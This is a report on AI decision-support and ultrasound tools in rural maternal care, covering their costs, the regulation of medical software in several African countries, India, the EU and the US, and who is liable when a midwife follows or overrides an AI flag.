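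AI ultrasound can be expensive to start. Atieno reports in *Portable AI Ultrasound Reducing Maternal Mortality in Sierra Leone* that BabyChecker costs €3,000 for the phone and probe and another €3,000 for the software, with a subscription to renew. It works offline, but charging the phone can be a problem in villages without electricity. The Tonkolili pilot, which appears to have used BabyChecker, averaged about 330 scans per facility. If each facility had one kit at that price, the equipment and first subscription would cost about €18 per scan, before renewals, repairs, gel or training.

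Maintenance can fail before the grant ends. In Burkina Faso, a broken laptop could take three to four weeks to repair, and the solar power could be out for one to two months. Technicians checked the panels only twice a year. Use of the tool fell from 29% of antenatal visits in 2013 to 15% in the first four months of 2014, the last period with available figures. Before accepting free devices, a ministry should find out who will pay for the first repair after the donor leaves, and include the cost in its own budget.

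One way to replace a grant is to charge women for scans. *Task sharing for increasing access to obstetric ultrasonography* discusses a business model for nurse-led scans in Nairobi's informal settlements, aimed at people on low and middle incomes. The model might work in a city with many potential customers, but in a poor rural district, fees could keep away the women who most need a scan. In Nepal, the cost of repeat tests similarly discouraged staff from ordering them.

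### Would the money save more lives elsewhere?

Critics of these tools can argue that clinics already know much of what they lack, namely staff, drugs and transport. Spending figures from Tanzania give this argument some support. QUALMAT cost about $13,900 per health centre per year, and the improvement in quality was too small or uncertain to distinguish from chance. The average centre spent about $12,900 on all its antenatal and childbirth care in 2013, so the same money could have roughly doubled that spending.

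The usual reply is that shortages will last for years and midwives need advice in the meantime. If a district has one ambulance, someone has to decide which woman travels in it. Early warning can also make transport easier to find. A woman the midwife flags on a weekday morning may be able to travel by minibus, but if she has a seizure at midnight, she needs the ambulance.

Running costs can also be modest. *Mobile Technology for Community Health in Ghana* assesses a programme that combined voice messages for mothers with electronic records and reminders for health workers. It estimates that running the programme would cost $17,618 a year per district, less than 1.6% of the district's budget, and that it could save 59,906 lives over ten years for $32 million, or about $530 each. That would be excellent value, but the number of lives saved is a model projection, and much of the benefit may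 come from the messages to mothers.

The losses at each step multiply, as in the earlier PIERS on the Move calculation, and this helps show when each side is likely to be right. In a hypothetical district, 100 women a year develop severe pre-eclampsia. Staff recognise half of them, and 60% of those get the drug and reach a working hospital, so 30 women are treated. A tool that raised recognition from 50% to 70% would bring the total to 42, as would better supplies and transport that raised the 60% to 84%. Doing both would bring it to about 59, so each kind of spending makes the other more valuable.

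If only 20% of the recognised women get magnesium sulphate and reach a working hospital, ten women are treated, and the same tool adds only four. Raising the 20% to 50% would instead add 15. In a district like this, money for the drug and transport should come first unless the tool is much cheaper.

The reply about shortages is also weaker when the tool uses the resources the clinic is shortest of. A laptop that takes an extra day of staff time each week makes a shortage of midwives worse. A short risk score on a phone the midwife already carries costs little and takes a few minutes, so it is easy to justify alongside better supplies. A €6,000 ultrasound kit is harder to justify for a clinic that has no urine strips.

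Before buying a tool, a district could use the kind of hospital review described earlier to trace where the last 20 women with eclampsia lost time. If most had recently attended a clinic where nobody noticed the danger, a decision tool might help. If midwives had recognised the danger but waited hours for a car, the district should spend the money on transport. Such a review leaves out women who died before reaching hospital, so it will probably underestimate the need for transport.

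## Who holds the final decision, and who answers for mistakes?

Developers of these tools usually promise that a person stays in charge. For example, CraneAILabs' *v2.1-instruct-medgemma-bf16*, which describes a cautious model related to the one in EaseHealth, states, "The clinician makes all decisions." Whether that is true in a given clinic depends more on the midwife's employer, her professional rules and the law than on the developer.

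### What she needs in order to decide

A midwife needs the authority to disregard the tool. If her ministry's protocol requires her to refer every flagged woman, she breaks that protocol by keeping one at the clinic, whatever the developer has promised. She also needs the knowledge, equipment and time to check the flag. The cautious Crane model makes checking a little harder because a midwife cannot ask it follow-up questions, such as why it flagged possible eclampsia.

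A reasonable override must not count against the clinician. Penda Health let its clinicians dismiss red warnings, but each dismissal worsened a personal score that managers watched. An employer can formally give clinicians the final decision and still penalize them for overriding the tool.

The record also affects how an override is judged later. If the woman has a seizure, a log entry that reads only "flag dismissed" looks like carelessness, but one that also gives two normal blood pressure readings and a time for the next check shows that the clinician made a clinical judgement.

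TechDispatch (2025), a publication of the EU's data protection supervisor, questions several common assumptions about human oversight, including that overseers have the authority to decide and a workable way to override the system. A ministry can check both assumptions by asking midwives what happened the last time they disagreed with the tool.

### What WHO recommends

WHO (2019) recommends decision support on health workers' mobile devices, but only under one condition. According to a blog post in BMJ, the tool should serve "tasks that are already defined as within the scope of practice" for the worker using it, meaning tasks that the law or a professional council allows someone with her qualification to perform. The post describes this condition as a clear warning. WHO rated the certainty of the evidence for this recommendation as very low to moderate.

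WHO's later principles for health AI begin with human autonomy. According to Diplomatic Courier, this includes letting people choose whether to use an AI system for a particular decision.

WHO has also published *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024), which gives guidance on large multimodal models, language models that can handle images or sound as well as text. Gavi reports that WHO accepts that AI will do some harm, makes recommendations on liability and calls for ways to compensate injured patients. All of this is advice to governments, companies and health services. It creates no duty for a clinic until a government writes it into law or a ministry puts it into a protocol.

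### Rules in five countries

Uganda, Kenya, Tanzania and Nigeria have little law written specifically for AI. A clinic's obligations come mostly from rules on medical devices, personal data and the health professions.

| Country | Medical software | Decisions made by software alone |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Regulator's 2026 guideline asks makers to prove safety and accuracy before sale | Data law gives people a right to object |
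| Tanzania | Notification for the lowest-risk class of device, full registration for the others | Similar right |
| Nigeria | Registration before sale or use | Similar right |
| Uganda | No comparable software guideline appears to exist | Similar right |
| India | Device rules have covered medical software since 2020 | No such right in the 2023 data law |

Kenya's position is the least clear. The Star (2026) reports that the Pharmacy and Poisons Board published its guideline in April and that software makers must now comply. *Kenya tightens oversight of medical device software* (Ouma, 2026) calls the same guideline a draft. In May the board was drafting rules for AI tools in healthcare, according to *Kenya Pushes Clinical-Level Oversight for AI Tools in Healthcare* (Ngugi, 2026). *Regulatory Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Achieng, 2025) treats Kenya's 2023 Digital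 Health Act as a foundation for overseeing AI because it covers data protection and patients' rights, although it does not explicitly regulate AI.

Nigeria's rule applies most directly to clinics. Under NAFDAC's *Guidelines for Registration of Software as a Medical Device (SaMD) in Nigeria* (2024), nobody may make, import, sell or use a medical device that the agency has not registered, so a clinic that uses an unregistered device breaks the rule, as does the company that supplied it. In Tanzania, the requirements depend largely on the device's risk class. According to MedDeviceGuide's *Tanzania TMDA Medical Device Registry Analysis*, 63% of the 4,671 devices on the national register are in the class that needs only notification.

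Whether an app counts as a medical device usually depends on what its developer says it is for. HelpMum designed its Nigerian assistant not to diagnose or prescribe, which may keep it outside medical device law. CraneAILabs also says its model provides no diagnoses, but it lists "differential diagnosis" (working out which conditions could explain the symptoms) among the model's intended uses. A regulator could therefore reasonably disregard the disclaimer.

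The data laws offer women less protection than the table suggests. According to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kenya*, Kenya's act gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a midwife reads the flag and refers the woman, a developer can say that the midwife decided, even if she followed the flag without thinking about it. TechDispatch questions the assumption that a human supervisor is enough to make a decision no longer automated. It is an open question how much thought a midwife must give a flag before the decision counts as hers.

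India is stricter about telemedicine. Its 2020 guidelines allow AI to assist a doctor but not to counsel patients or prescribe to them. They cover doctors who consult at a distance, so little in them applies to a nurse using an offline app in the same room as the woman.

### The EU's Article 14

The most detailed legal description of human oversight is in the EU's AI Act. European Commission's *Article 14* sets out what a developer must enable the overseer of a high-risk system to do:

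- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or override its output

The duty falls first on the developer, who must build the system so that people can oversee it. Organisations that use high-risk systems must also make sure that the people overseeing those systems are competent, as Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes.

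None of this yet applies to medical AI, even in Europe, because lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gives the current dates as 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a system already in use before its date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An ultrasound model that reaches the market in 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 14 for years.

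The duties may also shrink. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) reports that the May 2026 political deal included a way to limit the Act's requirements where they overlap with medical device law.

### The FDA's test of independent review

American law asks a narrower question, which is when decision-support software needs regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that software escapes regulation only if it meets four criteria:

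- It does not analyse medical images or signals from the body.
- It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision without directing it.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis of the recommendation, so that she need not rely mainly on the software.

FDA recommends that developers meet the last criterion by explaining in plain language how they built and tested the software and on which patients. The output should also flag missing or unexpected data for the patient. But FDA does not accept that software for urgent decisions can meet this criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review.

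FDA has not ruled on most of the tools covered here. The table gives the most likely result of applying its criteria to them.

| Tool | Regulated device? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed guideline app | Probably not | A professional can read the source herself |
| miniPIERS score | Probably | It predicts complications within 48 hours |
| Blind-sweep ultrasound | Yes | It analyses medical images |
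| Guatemalan Doppler app | Yes | It analyses a signal from the body |
| Assistant for planning antenatal care | Perhaps not | Staff have time to read the cited guideline |
| Assistant for emergencies | Yes | Staff have no time to review the basis |
| Assistant for mothers | Yes | It advises patients, not professionals |

miniPIERS is the surprising case. Its whole formula fits on a card, and FDA does not plan to enforce device rules for a similar score that predicts future heart disease from blood pressure and smoking. But FDA says it would regulate that score if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours. It gives no example at 48 hours, though a score that helps decide whether a woman travels tonight looks urgent enough. A readable formula does not help a midwife who has no time to read it.

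If the clinician cannot check the advice, it is sensible to have someone else check the software first. This is less useful to a rural clinic in a country whose regulator cannot do that checking. Such a country could easily copy the FDA's definitions, but it would still lack the reviewers to apply them.

*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, includes the criticism that the FDA's concern about automation bias rests on a single 2004 article about aviation. Experiments have since shown that wrong AI suggestions mislead doctors, so the concern is well founded. Those experiments give less support to the claim that urgency makes the bias worse. The Pakistani doctors, for example, had 75 minutes for six written cases.

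A clinic in Uganda or Tanzania is bound by its own country's law, the professional council's rules and the employer's protocols. Neither the FDA guidance nor Article 14 binds it, and the guidance doesn't bind American companies either, although the statute behind it does. Both still matter to the clinic indirectly, because a developer that also wants to sell in Europe or the United States has to design for those rules, and the clinic may get better documentation as a result.

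### When the tool suggests what a midwife may not do

An app gives the same answer to a clinical officer, a midwife and a community health worker, although the law allows them to do different things. MAM-AI, for example, puts the first steps of treatment before any advice to refer the patient. When asked about a placenta that has not come out, it might describe removing the placenta by hand, which a midwife at a basic facility can usually do but a community health worker generally cannot.

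The app's advice does not change what she is allowed to do. If she goes ahead with the procedure and the woman bleeds to death, having followed the app is unlikely to protect her, and WHO's condition suggests that the ministry should not have given her the app for that purpose. If the woman was already bleeding heavily and no one else was within two hours, many legal systems would make some allowance for the emergency, but it is uncertain how far that would cover a procedure she learned from a phone.

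In the PIERS on the Move trials, community health workers gave magnesium sulphate injections, a task that health systems often reserve for nurses and doctors. The programme assigned them this task and trained them for it, and the app only advised when to do it. That order fits WHO's condition. The World Medical Association is warier of such changes and warns in its resolution on task shifting that the quality of care may fall, particularly when less-trained workers take over medical judgement and decision-making.

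Della Ripa and colleagues point out that most health systems do not include ultrasound in a midwife's scope of practice, so current policies do not protect midwives who scan. A physician they interviewed called for a policy review to define who may scan and to protect those people from lawsuits, which the physician said were becoming common. In India, a 1994 law intended to prevent sex selection also restricts ultrasound in pregnancy to registered facilities and qualified operators, and it is unclear whether an AI model that never shows the baby's sex would be exempt.

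Several of the people Della Ripa and colleagues interviewed wanted midwives to use ultrasound only for screening, with a specialist confirming any abnormality. A midwife could then say that a scan suggests a low placenta and that the hospital should check it, without making a diagnosis. This does not solve the problem for gestational age, because staff will act on the estimate without a second scan.

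### Following a wrong flag

An obstetrician in the same study imagined an AI scan that wrongly reports a baby in distress, leading the doctor to deliver a healthy baby prematurely. "Do I blame the clinician or you blame the machine?" the obstetrician asked. The person who interprets an ordinary ultrasound is responsible for the interpretation, but nobody in the room interprets an AI scan.

The legal systems of all five countries draw on English law. A patient who sues for negligence generally has to show that someone owed her a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard and injured her as a result. Suppose a tool wrongly flags severe pre-eclampsia. The midwife starts magnesium sulphate and gives further doses overnight without checking the woman's breathing, reflexes or urine output, and the woman stops breathing.

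The midwife's mistake here is that she didn't do all the required checks, not that she believed the flag. Guidelines require those checks for every woman on the drug, whoever made the diagnosis. If she had done them all and the woman had still come to harm, a claim against the midwife would be weak. It would be weaker still if she couldn't have detected the error, such as a wrong gestational age in a woman with no earlier scan.

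In either case, the developer can argue that the midwife's decision, rather than the software, caused the injury. The patient would have to prove that the software was faulty, possibly against a company abroad, which takes records and experts that a rural family can rarely afford. She might also have to show that software counts as a "product" under the country's liability law. An EU directive that treats software as a product is due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, but the question often remains open elsewhere.

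Several organisations may also contribute to one answer. If EaseHealth gives a wrong answer, Google, Crane AI Labs and the body that wrote Uganda's national guidelines can each blame another.

### Overriding a correct flag

Suppose the flag is right. The midwife measures the woman's blood pressure twice more, finds it normal, asks about symptoms and tells her to come back the next morning, but the woman has a seizure that night.

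Overriding a flag for a woman who turns out to be ill is not necessarily negligent. In the earlier example of 1,000 women, a midwife who follows a sound policy of checking each flag would override about 90 of them, and two or three of those women would turn out to be ill. A court, a disciplinary panel or a grieving family will see only one of those two or three cases, and not the 87 or so women who avoided a needless journey.

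When a midwife dismisses a correct warning, the tool's record leaves her in a worse position than an ordinary missed diagnosis would. Lawyers would otherwise have to argue about what she should have noticed, but the file contains the warning and the minute she dismissed it. A midwife who understands this has a reason to refer every woman the tool flags, which protects the midwife but may not be best for the women. A needless journey costs a family money and causes worry, but it seldom leads to a lawsuit.

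| Who might answer | Wrong flag, midwife follows it | Correct flag, midwife overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Midwife | Did she do the checks that the treatment requires? | Did she check properly, record the result and plan a follow-up? |
| Clinic or employer | Did it train her? It usually also answers for her negligence at work | Did a broken cuff or an impossible workload prevent a proper check? |
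| Developer | Was the software faulty, or did the developer hide a known weakness? | Had constant false alarms taught staff to dismiss flags? |
| Ministry | Did it buy or approve the tool without adequate testing? | Did its protocol allow overrides, and on what grounds? |

The ministry's protocol may matter more than anything in the app. If the protocol lets staff override a flag after two normal readings, the midwife has a good defence. If it requires referral, she has broken a rule even though her clinical reasoning was sound. In a public clinic the ministry may also be her employer, so it could judge her by a protocol it wrote.

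Courts in these countries do not appear to have decided a case about a clinician and AI advice, so it is unclear whether they will treat a tool's warning as part of the standard expected of a reasonable midwife, or whether they will find a clinic negligent if it owns a tool but doesn't use it. Laguitan and Bernardino (2025), in *Can AI Bridge or Widen Maternal Health Inequities?*, argue that regulators should define in advance who is responsible when AI outputs cause harm. A compensation scheme of the kind WHO favours could go further if it paid injured women without making them prove who was at fault, but poor countries may prefer to spend the money on treatments such as magnesium sulphate.

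### Is the midwife there to take the blame?

Some critics think that rules requiring human oversight do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight such policies require. As a result, he argues, the policies give false reassurance, because a government can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person in charge of it.

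In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that people who work with automated systems can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of Elish's cases is the Air France crash of 2009. The autopilot disconnected without warning, the pilots lost control, and much of the public discussion centred on their errors rather than on the automation that had left them with so little practice.

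A lone midwife closely fits this description. She did not choose the tool, its threshold or the number of staff on the night shift, and she has less power than anyone else who might be held responsible for a mistake. The statement that "the clinician makes all decisions" can be a sincere safety principle while also protecting others from legal liability.

There are still reasonable arguments for keeping the midwife in the decision. At the bedside she can learn things the software does not know, and in the 1,000-woman example a good check did better than following every flag. Without her, the app's output alone would determine who travels. Elish's argument also does not excuse every mistake. A midwife who sends home a woman having seizures because the app raised no flag deserves some of the blame.

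The law also limits a clinician's financial risk, since an employer usually pays for an employee's negligence. But she can still lose her licence, or face a criminal sentence if she is prosecuted and convicted. Elish is at least as concerned with disgrace and punishment as with money.

How well a midwife can oversee the AI depends on the output. She can check a blood pressure flag if the clinic has a second cuff. In the ninth month, she has almost nothing to compare an estimate of gestational age with, so her oversight of it is close to nominal and it would be unfair to hold her responsible for that number.

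Green would keep people involved but require the institution to justify the algorithm before using it, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to open that justification to public review. By this standard, no ministry could yet defend relying on midwives to catch an offline tool's errors, because nobody has published a test of whether they can. The standard seems too strict for a simple risk score but about right for a language model that advises on treatment.

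*Equity-centred, nurse-led implementation of artificial intelligence in community maternal and child health* (Alruwaili and Paul-Chima, 2026) proposes to address the imbalance of power by giving nurses and communities authority over how health services introduce such tools. A midwife who had helped to choose the threshold would have less reason to feel set up to fail. The framework is still only a proposal, and it would require time from the people with the least to spare.

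### How actual programmes divide the decision

| Tool | Who makes the decision | What constrains or supports that person |
|---|---|---|
| PIERS on the Move | Community health worker, with the woman's agreement | The programme had assigned the treatment tasks in advance |
| Crane AI Labs' cautious model | Health worker | The model refuses questions about treatment and doses |
| MAM-AI | Nurse or midwife | The app cites passages and asks her to confirm doses locally |
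| Aletheia | Clinician | She can save the output, correct it or save nothing |
| AI Consult | Clinical officer | She must acknowledge red warnings, and managers track the unresolved ones |
| PeriWatch at Area 25 | Senior doctor, for serious alerts | Staff follow a procedure for passing alerts upwards |
| SMARThealth Pregnancy | Doctor, for high-risk cases | The app sends the case to a health centre |

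The bottom two rows describe human oversight as most people imagine it, with someone more highly trained than the user reviewing the case. Both need a connection or a doctor in the building. Offline tools can't offer this, so their developers restrict the software's output instead. Excluding doses from that output reduces one kind of error, but the health worker still has to decide without a second opinion.

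Of these arrangements, only AI Consult has detailed evidence on overrides, and it is also the one where managers watched clinicians most closely. Clinicians using the offline tools are freer to disagree, but because nobody is watching, a midwife who was right to override the tool has no witness to support the decision.

### What women are told

The woman herself decides whether to accept a referral. In the PIERS on the Move trials, some women declined a referral the app advised. If the midwife tells her only that she must go because of the app's warning, she has little basis for deciding. She needs to know how often such warnings are right, what the midwife found on checking, and what could happen if she does not go.

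It is less clear whether the midwife must also tell the woman that software was involved. Since August 2026, EU law has required companies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system. In a clinic, the midwife interacts with the system, so the rule probably doesn't require anyone to tell the woman, and the African and Indian rules described above don't clearly require it either. Women may still care whether AI is used. In the survey by Della Ripa and colleagues, 82.5% of respondents thought ordinary portable ultrasound would increase trust between women and health workers, but only 60% thought the AI version would. One interviewee expected blind sweeps to disappoint mothers because they want to see the baby.

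The woman should also be told beforehand what the scan might reveal. The interviewees disagreed about whether AI ultrasound should look for congenital abnormalities. A midwife thought the mother would benefit from knowing early, so that she could decide what to do before the birth. A physician who works on policy called this screening "a slippery slope", because it requires a kind of counselling that midwives do not now give. If the nearest specialist is a day away and the law forbids abortion, a woman may reasonably prefer not to know.

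A woman's consent to care doesn't cover what happens to her data. Laguitan and Bernardino want the consent process to explain clearly how anyone will use that data. An accurate explanation depends on the tool. CraneAILabs says no patient data leaves the device, while HelpMum's app uploads conversations when it reconnects. Some of the people Della Ripa and colleagues interviewed feared that data would end up on American companies' servers and that supposedly anonymous records would be easy to trace back to a patient.

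In rural maternity care, a signature is weak evidence that a woman gave informed and voluntary consent to the use of an app. A woman in labour cannot properly consider a page about data storage, and one who lives three hours from the next clinic may think that refusing the app means refusing care. An antenatal visit is a better time to explain the app, provided the midwife can offer to measure her blood pressure and feel her abdomen without the phone.
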